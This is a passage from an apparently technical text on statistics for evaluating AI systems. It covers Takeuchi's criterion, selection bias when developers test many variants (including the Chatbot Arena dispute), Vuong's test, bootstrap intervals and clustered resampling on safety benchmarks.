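Researchers have tried the criterion on neural networks for another purpose, predicting the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's average loss on its training data and on new data. Thomas and colleagues made the first serious attempt on deep networks, training small image classifiers on pictures shrunk to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. Across five architectures, three datasets and a range of training settings, the Takeuchi correction tracked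 the gap closely, and much better than the curvature matrix alone. In a smaller experiment, it also tracked the gap better than Akaike's count of parameters.

The experiment used test data to compute both matrices, though. Anyone with test data can measure the gap directly, so the experiment is more useful as support for the theory than as a practical tool.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, went much further, with more than 5,000 trained networks, 12 architectures and four image datasets. They also used held-out data for the correction. The results depended heavily on the kind of network. Some of the correlations between the estimated correction and the gap were:

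| Network and images | Parameters per training image | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.77 |
| Two layers, TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 |

These figures come from the ratio of the two traces, an approximation that takes little computation. With the full matrices, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27) for the two-layer network but still −0.68 for the three-layer network. A negative correlation means that networks with larger predicted gaps tended to have smaller real gaps.

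Naganuma and colleagues explain the pattern by how close each network is to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features and it behaves almost like a linear model. They use parameters per training image as a rough indicator of this closeness, though a purely linear three-layer network with shortcut connections had a correlation of 0.90 at a ratio of only 0.02.

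Outside this regime, neural networks violate the formula's assumptions that there is a single best-fitting parameter and that the curvature matrix has an inverse. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output, so there are always several equally good solutions. The parameters can also move in some directions without changing the output. For instance, if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value. The curvature in those directions is zero, so $\mathbf{A}^{-1}$ does not exist.

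The usual fixes are to ignore directions with very little curvature, as Thomas and colleagues did, or to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Either choice can determine the result. For example, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 and a gradient variance of 0.001 adds 10 to the correction if the analyst keeps it and nothing if the analyst ignores it. Another criterion, WAIC, suits such models better in theory, but it requires sampling many plausible settings of all the parameters, which Naganuma and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large networks.

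Memory is another obstacle because the matrices have one row and one column for each parameter. The exact calculation for ResNet-8, a small network by current standards, would take about 200 terabytes. By the same arithmetic, an AI system with 70 billion parameters would need about 40 billion terabytes. The approximations avoid this problem, but a high correlation shows only that they rank networks in roughly the right order, not that subtracting the estimate gives the right loss.

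Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the criterion may suit large language models because they have many parameters relative to their data. The scaling study they cite as support is evidence against this, at least if every token counts as an observation. Its best-known model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 0.05 parameters per token, which is close to the ratios at which the correlation no longer held.

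The Takeuchi criterion is most promising for use during development. In one experiment, on a single network and a single dataset, Naganuma and colleagues stopped unpromising training runs early. They kept the run that would eventually have been the best when they used the criterion to choose, but the third best when they used the ordinary validation loss.

### The best of several variants

Developers usually finish with several candidate versions of a system, test them all and release one. Even if nobody trained on the benchmark, choosing the version with the best score makes that score too good.

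Suppose a developer tests ten variants, each with a true harm rate of 20%, on separate samples of about 280 prompts and chooses the one with the lowest measured rate. The standard error for each variant is 2.4 percentage points. The smallest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen variant will have a measured harm rate of around 16.3% on average, about 3.7 points below its true rate. An ordinary 95% interval around that measured rate contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. If a competitor tests an equally safe system once, the chosen variant will look safer ten times out of eleven.

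Each additional variant adds less to the expected gain from luck, which is about 4.8 points with 27 variants and 5.4 with 50. The gain is also smaller if the developer tests all the variants on the same prompts, because their scores then share the error from the random selection of prompts. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from picking the best of ten is 2.6 points.

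Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true rates of the ten variants also had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best-looking one would appear about 5.2 points safer than average, and half of that lead would reflect a true difference. The developer is right to release that variant but should correct its score for the other half before publishing it.

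### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. It measures general preference rather than safety, but the selection problem is the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could choose which one to publish. The researchers asked anonymous systems who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

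Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy ratings is too high on average. Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about the size of the effect. Their own figures are inconsistent. They say in one passage that testing 10 variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

The researchers also tested the site itself by submitting the same system twice under different names. One copy received 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other systems ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger system received 1,097 and 1,059. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose systems compete on the leaderboard.

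LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. It says that the site's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points when each received 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the critics' simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

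A rough calculation supports the operators on the amount of luck. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points. The two identical submissions had much wider intervals, about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between them is quite ordinary. But Singh and colleagues' argument does not depend on the gap being surprising, because if luck alone can put four competitors between two copies of the same system, a developer who may publish the higher-scoring copy has an advantage over one who submits once.

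The operators' defence that the selection is real also doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. A company that tests 27 variants on the site's own users will probably find one that those users like unusually well. That is a real improvement on the leaderboard, but a competitor with one entry has no chance to improve in the same way.

### Why fresh prompts work and the criterion does not

The Takeuchi correction can't remove this kind of luck. It depends on $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, which describe how a model's parameters respond to the data used to fit them, while the luck of the best variant depends on the number of variants, the standard error of each score and the correlation between their errors. Each of the ten variants is a fixed system tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it, so its Takeuchi correction is zero and the 3.7 points of luck remain in the winner's score.

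The two kinds of optimism also shrink at different rates as the data grows. Per observation, the Takeuchi correction is the trace divided by $n$, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter. The optimism from picking the best variant shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so the same increase only halves it.

With fresh prompts, the developer chooses the variant on one set and measures it on another. The choice doesn't depend on the second set, so the new score is right on average and the standard interval has its usual coverage. Only the winner needs the second test, so in the example the developer needs just 280 answers beyond the 2,800 already collected.

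The fresh prompts must come from the same question universe, and they stop being fresh once somebody uses the result to make another choice. They also don't help if the developer chose a lenient grader, since the same grader would mark the new answers.

If no new prompts are available, the developer can say how many variants it tested and widen the interval. For ten variants, using 2.8 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96 guarantees roughly 95% coverage for whichever one the developer picks. In the example, the margin grows from 4.7 to 6.7 points. Singh and colleagues would also require the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

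The operators chose to require fresh votes instead. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, a released system's rating was "provisional" until the system had collected 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a "preliminary" label to any system that had been tested anonymously before its release, until it had "enough fresh votes", without specifying how many.

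How well this works depends on whether the old votes stay in the rating. If 3,000 votes from the selection stage are kept and 2,000 fresh ones are added, three fifths of the luck from selection remains. A rating based only on the fresh votes would have none of that luck.

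## Testing which of two wrong models is closer to the truth

An information criterion estimates how much better one statistical model would predict new data than another, but it gives no range for that estimate. A test that the economist Quang Vuong published in 1989 gives a range, and it doesn't require either model to be correct. Of the methods in the proposal, it comes closest to treating two AI systems as wrong models of some true behaviour. But when the systems are already trained, it is the ordinary paired test applied to log probabilities instead of harm verdicts.

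### Why neither model should be the null hypothesis

A classical test takes one model as the null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be surprising under that model. When both models are false, the test can reject the one closer to the truth. Suppose two analysts forecast the harm rate of a new system, one at 10% and the other at 20%, and the true rate is 14%. The 10% forecast is closer, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0080 against 0.0123. But a one-sided test at the 5% level, with 10% as the null hypothesis and 20% as the alternative, rejects the 10% forecast about a third of the time with 100 results and about 98% of the time with 1,000. More data make this mistake more likely because they give stronger evidence that the rate isn't 10%, and the test's only alternative is 20%.

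In *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) found more generally that when both models are wrong, the error rate of a classical test can approach 100% as the sample grows.

Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, used a different null hypothesis, which is that the two models are equally far from the truth. The alternatives are that the first is closer or that the second is. For models $f$ and $g$ and a true distribution $P$, the difference between the divergences is

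$$D(P\,\|\,g)-D(P\,\|\,f)=\text{E}_P[\log f(x)-\log g(x)]$$

Each divergence contains the term $\text{E}_P[\log P(x)]$, which cancels. The analyst can therefore estimate the difference without knowing $P$, by averaging the log ratio over the data. With $r_i=\log f(x_i)-\log g(x_i)$ for each observation, an average of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar r}{s/\sqrt n}$$

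The analyst concludes at the 5% level that $f$ is closer to the truth if $z$ is above 1.96, and that $g$ is closer if $z$ is below −1.96. If $z$ is between these values, the test doesn't establish which model is closer.

In the forecasting example, each harmful answer contributes a log ratio of $\ln(0.1/0.2)=-0.69$ and each safe one $\ln(0.9/0.8)=0.12$. At the true rate of 14%, the log ratios average 0.0043 with a standard deviation of 0.28. With 1,000 results, $z$ averages about 0.5, so the test is usually inconclusive. It would need about 34,000 results to have an 80% chance of choosing the 10% forecast.

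A model can clearly win Vuong's test and still be poor. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) points out that the test cannot detect that all the candidates are misspecified. Suppose two systems assign probabilities to yes-or-no labels, and the log probability of the correct label averages −0.90 for one and −0.92 for the other. With enough data, the test would pick the first, but both systems would do worse than giving every label a probability of 50%, which scores −0.69.

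### Models that make the same predictions

The $z$ statistic follows a normal curve only if the best-fitting versions of the two models make different predictions. If their predictions are identical, every log ratio at the best-fitting parameters is zero, and any difference in how well the models fit the data comes from noise in the parameter estimates. Vuong showed that the log likelihood ratio then follows the distribution of a weighted sum of squared normal draws, called a weighted chi-square distribution.

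The choice of distribution changes the conclusion in the AdvBench example. One statistical model gives systems A and B the same harm rate and another gives them separate rates. If the systems are equally safe, the best-fitting versions of these models coincide, so the $z$ formula doesn't apply. The separate-rate model's log likelihood is 2.99 higher, and using the formula anyway would give about 1.9, just short of significance. Under the correct distribution, twice the difference (5.98) is a squared standard normal draw multiplied by 0.44, the gap between the two models' Takeuchi corrections (2 and 1.56). Dividing 5.98 by 0.44 gives 13.6, the square of 3.7. The paired difference of 5 points, divided by its standard error of 1.34, is also 3.7.

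An analyst often can't tell in advance which distribution applies, because two models may make identical predictions in some populations and different ones in others. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) describes the usual procedure for such "overlapping" models. The analyst first tests whether the models are distinguishable in the population of interest, and compares their fit only if they are. According to *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000), the whole procedure has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in large samples if both steps use the 5% level.

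The sample size needed depends on how similar the models are. A model with ten extra parameters gains roughly five units of log likelihood from fitting noise. This gain may hardly matter when the models' predictions differ a lot, but when the predictions are nearly the same, it can dominate the comparison and make the test favour the larger model too often.

*Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) rejects Vuong's two-step procedure, partly because the first step can distort the procedure's overall error rate, and uses a later test by Schennach and Wilhelm instead. Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, keeps the basic statistic but corrects it for noise-fitting and keeps its estimated variance from falling to zero. In large samples, this single-step test keeps the false alarm rate at or below the stated level, however similar the models are. It can also detect real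 differences much better than the two-step version, and it led to different conclusions on voter turnout data. Liao and Shi (2020), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models*, extend the approach to models without a fixed number of parameters.

### Two AI systems with nothing left to fit

These complications come from fitting parameters to the same data that the analyst uses for the comparison. Two trained AI systems have no such parameters. Suppose each prompt $x_i$ has a correct label $y_i$, and each system assigns a probability to every possible label. A system's log score on the prompt is the log of the probability it gave to the correct label, and the log ratio is the difference between the two log scores:

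$$r_i=\log p_A(y_i\,|\,x_i)-\log p_B(y_i\,|\,x_i)$$

If the prompts are independent draws, the $r_i$ are too, and the central limit theorem applies to their average. Dennis and colleagues derive the same result for any two fully specified models, whether or not either is correct. The analyst doesn't need a penalty for parameters or a preliminary test.

Vuong's $z$ is then the average paired difference divided by its standard error, as in Miller's method, except that Vuong's variance formula divides by $n$, as the robust formula does. Shi's correction isn't needed either. If two systems gave identical probabilities on every prompt, every difference would be zero and there would be nothing to test. The test would be less reliable if a minor update changed the probabilities on just 10 of 400 prompts, because the normal approximation would then depend on only those ten.

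Grouped prompts cause the same problem here as they do for harm rates. *Model Selection in Panel Data Models* (2026) generalizes Vuong's test to panel data, in which the same units appear repeatedly.

### A lead of 16 that isn't decisive

Suppose 400 labelled prompts give a mean log-score difference of 0.02 nats in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A's total lead is 8 nats, so the correct labels were about 3,000 ($e^8$) times as probable under A as under B. Statisticians usually report twice the difference in log likelihood, which here is 16. Taper, Lele and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the global and local uncertainty in scientific evidence*, count anything above 7 on that scale as strong evidence.

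The paired calculation gives much weaker evidence. The standard error of the mean difference is $0.25/\sqrt{400}=0.0125$, so $z$ is 1.6 and the 95% interval runs from −0.0045 to 0.0445 nats per prompt. On the doubled scale, the lead of 16 has an interval from −3.6 to 35.6.

The guarantee that makes a factor of 3,000 look decisive holds only when one of the two models is correct. If B's probabilities were exactly right, A would build up a lead this large at most once in about 3,000 tests. Suppose instead that both systems were wrong and equally far from the truth, and that the standard deviation was still 0.25 nats per prompt. The total over 400 prompts would have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and one system or the other would lead by at least 8 nats about 11% of the time. *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence* (2021), the journal version of the paper by Taper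 and colleagues, warns that the probability of strong but misleading evidence can be as high as 50% when the models are misspecified.

It matters here that both systems are wrong models, but the ordinary paired standard error is enough to account for this. The analyst would need about 1,230 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 nats.

### Other measures of fit

Golden extended Vuong's test from log likelihood to most measures of fit that are smooth and average a loss over the observations. The measure can include a penalty for parameters, as long as the penalty's effect on the average shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Akaike's penalty meets this condition, and so does the larger one in Schwarz's criterion (BIC).

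One of Golden's examples has just four observations, 2, 3, 10 and 3, and two normal models with variances fixed at 1 and 2. The average loss is 6.04 for the first model and 3.83 for the second, so a model selection criterion alone would select the second. Golden calculates a $z$ of 1.75, which is not significant. He uses 2.53 as the standard deviation of the differences, but the correct value is about 2.9, which gives a $z$ of 1.5, also not significant. Four observations are far too few for a normal approximation, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

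Golden's test requires a smooth loss because the models it compares have fitted parameters. For two systems that are already trained, any loss with finite variance works. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, the statistic is the paired $z$ for the score difference. Comparing harm rates and comparing log scores are therefore the same test with different losses.

### Which safety evaluations have log scores

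A log score requires a labelled outcome and a probability that the system assigned to it. Multiple-choice safety questions qualify if the analyst can read the probability of each option. Forecasts qualify once the outcomes are known. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard can also qualify if the analyst has their output probabilities and human labels of which texts are unsafe.

Tests of free-text answers usually don't qualify, because lists like AdvBench have no reference answers and many companies don't reveal the probabilities behind their systems' answers. Long agent runs are even harder to compare this way. There are usually many safe ways to do a task, so analysts have no single correct run whose probability they could compare. An agent may also take hundreds of actions, with results that depend on the software around it.

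Asking each prompt many times and counting the outcomes doesn't fully solve this. Any kind of outcome that never appears gets an estimated probability of zero, and so a log score of minus infinity.

Even where log scores are available, a few prompts can dominate them. Suppose we added one prompt to the 400 in the example, and A gave its correct label a probability of 0.03% while B gave it 90%. A would score 8 nats lower than B on that prompt, which would cancel its whole lead. A squared-error score, based on the gap between the probability and the outcome, limits the effect of any single prompt, and Golden's version of the test can use this score.

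A better log score also doesn't guarantee fewer harmful choices. Suppose every question has one safe and one harmful option. System A always assigns the safe option a probability of 55%, while system B assigns it 99% on nine questions in ten and 20% on the rest. B's average log score is much better (−0.17 versus −0.60). But if each system picks its more probable option, A never chooses the harmful one, while B chooses it on 10% of questions.

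### Information criteria with bootstrap intervals

For statistical models that do have fitted parameters, Taper and colleagues give the fullest version of the proposal to combine information criteria with the bootstrap. They use Schwarz's criterion, whose penalty grows with the sample. On the doubled scale, the evidence for model 1 over model 2 is

$$\text{Ev}=2(L_1-L_2)-(k_1-k_2)\ln n$$

where $L$ is a model's maximized log likelihood and $k$ its number of parameters. The bootstrap then has four steps:

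1. Draw $n$ observations with replacement from the $n$ in hand.
2. Refit both models to the resampled data.
3. Recompute the evidence on the resampled data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the limits of the interval from the quantiles of the results.

The analyst bootstraps the difference between the two models' criteria instead of bootstrapping each criterion separately. As with pairing, the reason is that the models' fits often rise and fall together, which separate intervals would not account for.

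Taper and colleagues call the result a "global" interval, which describes how much the evidence would vary if someone repeated the study with new data. For their "local" interval, the analyst still refits the models to each resample but evaluates them on the original data in step 3. This leaves only the uncertainty from estimating the parameters.

With two trained AI systems, there are no parameters to refit and no penalty. The global interval becomes an ordinary bootstrap interval for the paired log-score difference, about −3.6 to 35.6 in the example. The local interval shrinks to the single point 16 because nothing in it varies, so we can't use it to infer how the systems would compare on other prompts.

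The researchers classify evidence by strength and security. An absolute value below 4 is weak, one between 4 and 7 is "prognostic", and one above 7 is strong. Evidence is secure if the end of the interval nearest to zero is beyond 4, and very secure if it is beyond 7. They offer these thresholds as guidelines. By this scheme, the lead of 16 is strong but insecure, which matches the result of the paired test.

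Taper and colleagues also applied the method to a well-known study of how plant diversity recovered after wildfires at 90 sites in California. The original researchers had based their interpretation on a single best model. Taper and colleagues compared that model with nine versions that each left out one causal link. The global intervals gave strong and secure support to only three of the nine links. For two others, only the local interval was secure, so a repeat of the study might well have given an unclear result.

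### How the two intervals performed

Taper and colleagues tested the intervals on regressions with 100 observations, running 1,000 simulations for each of the 14 ways in which two models and the truth can relate to each other. The local 95% intervals contained their own target in 97% to 99% of simulations in all 14 cases. The global intervals contained theirs in 94% to 100% of simulations in twelve cases and 0% in the other two.

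In both failures, one model was a special case of the other, and the larger model was no closer to the truth. The larger model has one unnecessary parameter, so the true value of the evidence is the penalty for that parameter, $\ln 100\approx4.6$ in favour of the simpler model. But the larger model always fits the data at least slightly better because it also fits noise, so every estimate and the whole interval fall below 4.6.

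Two equally safe AI systems would produce this situation on a benchmark, because the shared-rate model is a special case of the separate-rate model and both can describe the truth equally well. A bootstrap interval for the evidence would then never contain its target value, whereas a paired interval for the score difference would include the true value of zero about 95% of the time, given enough prompts.

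In another set of simulations, based on the wildfire models, the local interval gave strong and secure evidence for the better model 36.7% of the time and for the worse model 4.6% of the time when both models were badly misspecified. The corresponding rates for the global interval were 10.4% and 0.3%. When one model was correct, both intervals almost never gave such evidence for the worse model. The journal version, *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence*, recommends concentrating on the global interval for now, unless researchers can defend their models as approximately correct.

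### Bootstrapping a correction

The extended information criterion (EIC), from 1997, instead uses the bootstrap to estimate optimism. The analyst refits the model to each resample, measures the refitted model's log likelihood on that resample and on the original data, and averages the difference across resamples. Subtracting this average from the original log likelihood corrects for optimism, much as the Takeuchi penalty does. For the earlier model of 100 measurements with the wrong variance, either method would give a correction of about 4.

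The EIC is a single number, however many resamples are used to compute it. Taper and colleagues keep the whole distribution of resampled differences, so they can also report an interval. "Bootstrapped information criterion" can refer to either method, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Only the interval is useful for comparing trained AI systems, because they don't need the EIC's correction.

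### Why the penalty grows with the sample

Akaike's penalty is 2 per parameter on the scale of twice the log-likelihood. If a model has one unnecessary parameter and is otherwise correct, its gain from fitting noise exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, and Akaike's criterion then wrongly prefers it to the model without that parameter. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error rate, because the penalty doesn't grow with the sample. Schwarz's penalty is $\ln n$ per parameter, where $n$ is the number of observations, so the same error happens about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000.

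Golden found this pattern in a small simulation with 100 samples of each size. With 1,000 observations per sample, Akaike's criterion selected the model with the unnecessary parameter in 11 of the 100 samples, and Schwarz's did so in one.

Taper and colleagues want the probabilities of weak evidence and of misleading evidence to approach zero as the sample grows. This requires a penalty that grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $\log\log n$. Dennis and colleagues show that neither Akaike's criterion nor Takeuchi's meets this requirement. This matters less for someone who only wants good predictions, because one unnecessary parameter does little harm to predictions from a large sample.

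The growing penalty makes small but real effects harder to detect. In the AdvBench example, twice the log likelihood difference is 5.98, just below the penalty of $\ln 520\approx6.25$ for the second harm rate, so Schwarz's criterion slightly favours the model in which A and B are equally harmful. The global bootstrap interval for that evidence would run from about −8 to 5, with positive values favouring equal rates. An analyst who followed this method would therefore conclude that the data couldn't separate the two models, but the paired interval from the same 520 prompts puts A's harm rate 2.4 to 7.6 points below B's.

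Part of the gap arises because the separate-rate model treats the two systems' verdicts as independent and so makes no use of the pairing. The rest comes from the penalty, which protects against choosing separate rates when the true rates are equal. Two different AI systems almost never have exactly equal harm rates, so that protection is of little use here.

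## Choosing what to resample: prompts, tasks or developers

The interval of 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points in the AdvBench example treats the 520 prompts as independent draws. If many of them were rewordings of a few requests, they would provide less evidence than 520 separate requests, and the interval would be too narrow. The analyst must therefore choose a resampling unit, which is what the calculation treats as independently drawn. It could be a prompt, a scenario used to write many prompts, or a developer with several AI systems. Each unit suits a different claim, and the choice of unit often affects the interval's width far more than the choice between a textbook formula and a robust one.

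### One harm rate, several margins of error

For the biomedical benchmark BioDisclose, Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of 24 misuse scenarios, with five variants in each of four framings (role play, academic writing, historical reconstruction and a list of smaller questions). Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed technical detail in 44 of its 480 answers, or 9.2%.

A reader who cares only about those 480 prompts needs to allow only for randomness in Claude's answers, which was probably small because the researchers set the temperature to zero. For new prompts about the same 24 scenarios, the margin of error is roughly 2 points either way. For new scenarios it is about 7 points, based on the interval of 3.1% to 16.7% that Zhu and colleagues got by resampling whole scenarios. The usual formula, which treats all 480 prompts as independent, gives 2.6 points, which is slightly too wide for new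 prompts about the same scenarios and much too narrow for new scenarios.

The difference between the margins varied a lot across systems. Each margin below is half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| System | Detailed disclosure | Margin if prompts are independent | Margin from resampling scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 3.7 | 7.9 |
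| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 4.3 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 4.3 | 9.3 |

Gemini's disclosure rate depended mostly on the subject. It ranged from 17.5% to 60.0% across the six subjects, but only from 33.3% to 38.3% across the four framings. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 38.8% to 56.3% across subjects and from 19.2% to 67.5% across framings. Every scenario contains the same mix of framings, so resampling scenarios leaves that mix unchanged and DeepSeek's interval stays narrow.

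If the claim were about new framings, the order of the margins would reverse. Treating the four framings as the sample gives a margin of about 4 points for Gemini and 35 for DeepSeek. Four framings are far too few for a reliable interval, but DeepSeek's narrow interval still shouldn't be used as evidence about disguised requests in general.

### The inflation factor

A short formula gives the cost of clustering. Suppose each cluster contains $m$ results with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results in the same cluster have correlation $r$. The sum of the results in one cluster then has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. If the clusters are independent and there are $n$ results in total, the variance of their average is

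$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big]$$

The part in brackets is the inflation factor, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable value for $m$ when clusters differ in size. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the factor, so a factor of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider. Dividing $n$ by the factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would give the same information.

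The factor is 1 if the results in a cluster are unrelated and $m$ if they are always identical. This is why ten identical verdicts per prompt roughly tripled the standard error in the earlier example.

Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Miller measured the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors as 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, the two reading tests described earlier, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Solving the formula for the correlation gives roughly 0.54, 0.09 and 0.28 respectively. DROP also has larger clusters, with about 16 questions per passage against three or four in RACE-H. Even if DROP's correlation were as weak as RACE-H's, clustering would raise its standard error by about half.

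*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is more extreme. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.90. The inflation factor is about 40, so its thousands of questions give as much information as about 130 independent ones. The margin of error for a typical score grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the three leading systems are no longer distinguishable.

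Clustering by prompt makes almost no difference to the standard errors for Chatbot Arena votes, because users rarely submit the same prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000 between the clustered and ordinary standard errors in these data.

### Why more prompts per scenario soon stop helping

As $m$ grows, the effective number of results in one cluster rises toward a limit of $1/r$. Asking an AI grader to judge the same answer repeatedly can therefore add only a little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts on one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts on the study's main dataset. An analyst who treated them as ten independent verdicts would typically report a standard error too small by a factor of 2.8.

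The same limit applies to repeated runs of an agent. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 office tasks involving simulated email, calendars and documents, with five runs per task. In a pilot study, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48, which gives an inflation factor of 2.9 for five runs. Doubling the runs to ten per task would cut the variance of the average score by only 9%, whereas doubling the number of tasks would halve it. At that correlation, repeated runs of the benchmark's 24 safety tasks can never give more precision than 50 independent runs.

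### Pairing before clustering

To compare two systems on the same prompts, the analyst should first subtract one system's score from the other's on each prompt, then apply the clustered formula given earlier to these paired differences $d_i$ instead of the scores $s_i$.

Suppose the 520 AdvBench prompts covered 52 topics with ten prompts each. If the paired differences within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the inflation factor would be 1.9 and the standard error would rise from 1.34 to 1.85 points. The interval for A minus B would then run from −8.6 to −1.4. If the correlation were above about 0.29, the interval would include zero, even though A would still have 26 fewer unsafe answers than B.

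This calculation must use the correlation of the differences. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI systems name particular people, explains that using the correlation of the scores can give a badly wrong answer. In that study, results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.26, and each prompt had 20 results, so 2,400 results carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. That correction is right for comparing groups of prompts, such as prompts in two languages. For comparing AI systems that answered the same prompts, it would widen an interval that should get narrower, because whatever makes a prompt hard for both systems cancels when the analyst subtracts one system's scores from the other's.

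The effects of scenarios that are hard for both systems cancel in the same way. In BioDisclose, resampling scenarios gave margins of 12.1 points for Gemini and 9.3 points for Qwen. If the two rates were unrelated, the margin for their difference would be 15.2 points. Zhu and colleagues paired the results by scenario and got a margin of 8.7 points.

### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap can handle clusters if the analyst draws whole clusters instead of single results. For a difference between two systems on $C$ scenarios, the steps are:

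1. Put all the results from one scenario together, including those of both systems.
2. Draw $C$ scenarios with replacement from the $C$ in hand.
3. Keep every result from each scenario drawn, and count a scenario twice if it comes up twice.
4. Recompute the score difference.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this automatically once the user labels the clusters. When all clusters are the same size, the bootstrap standard error of a simple difference approaches the clustered formula's result as the number of resamples grows. Both standard errors are slightly too small when there are few clusters. The usual correction multiplies them by $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$, which adds about 2% with 24 clusters and 12% with five.

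The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems protect users from rental scams, using 20 fictional housing situations with 15 conversations each. One of their measures was how often a system identified the right problem when it stepped in. Llama 3.1 stepped in during 58 scam conversations and identified the right problem in 28. Both numbers would change with different housing situations, so the researchers recomputed both in every resample.

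Their results also include a case where clustering narrowed the interval. GPT-4.1-mini stepped in during half of the 240 scam conversations. Treating the conversations as independent gives a margin of 6.3 points, while resampling the housing situations gives 5.4. Perhaps GPT-4.1-mini reacted to certain kinds of scam in nearly every situation. Each situation contains the same mix of scams, so its intervention rate would then hardly vary between situations. For GPT-4o, resampling situations widened the margin from 6.3 to 11 points on the same conversations.

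Clustering sometimes matters less. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems propose research ideas based on 200 small groups of papers, then had a fifth compare every pair of proposals within each group. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. With either method, the four systems ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

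The choice of what to resample mattered more in the office tasks. With the benchmark's full set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions in 23% of its runs on the safety tasks and GPT-5.4 in 7%. If all 120 runs of each system were independent, the interval for the 16-point gap would run from about 7 to 25 points. Li and colleagues averaged the runs within each task and resampled tasks. Combining their two published intervals without pairing gives roughly −2 to 34 points. Pairing by task might narrow that interval, but Li and colleagues found no significant difference between any two systems in their paired tests, which they corrected for 45 comparisons.

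### Clean results on related prompts

Neither the clustered formula nor the bootstrap works when every answer is safe, because estimating a correlation requires variation in the answers. The analyst has to take the correlation from another source or make a cautious assumption about it.

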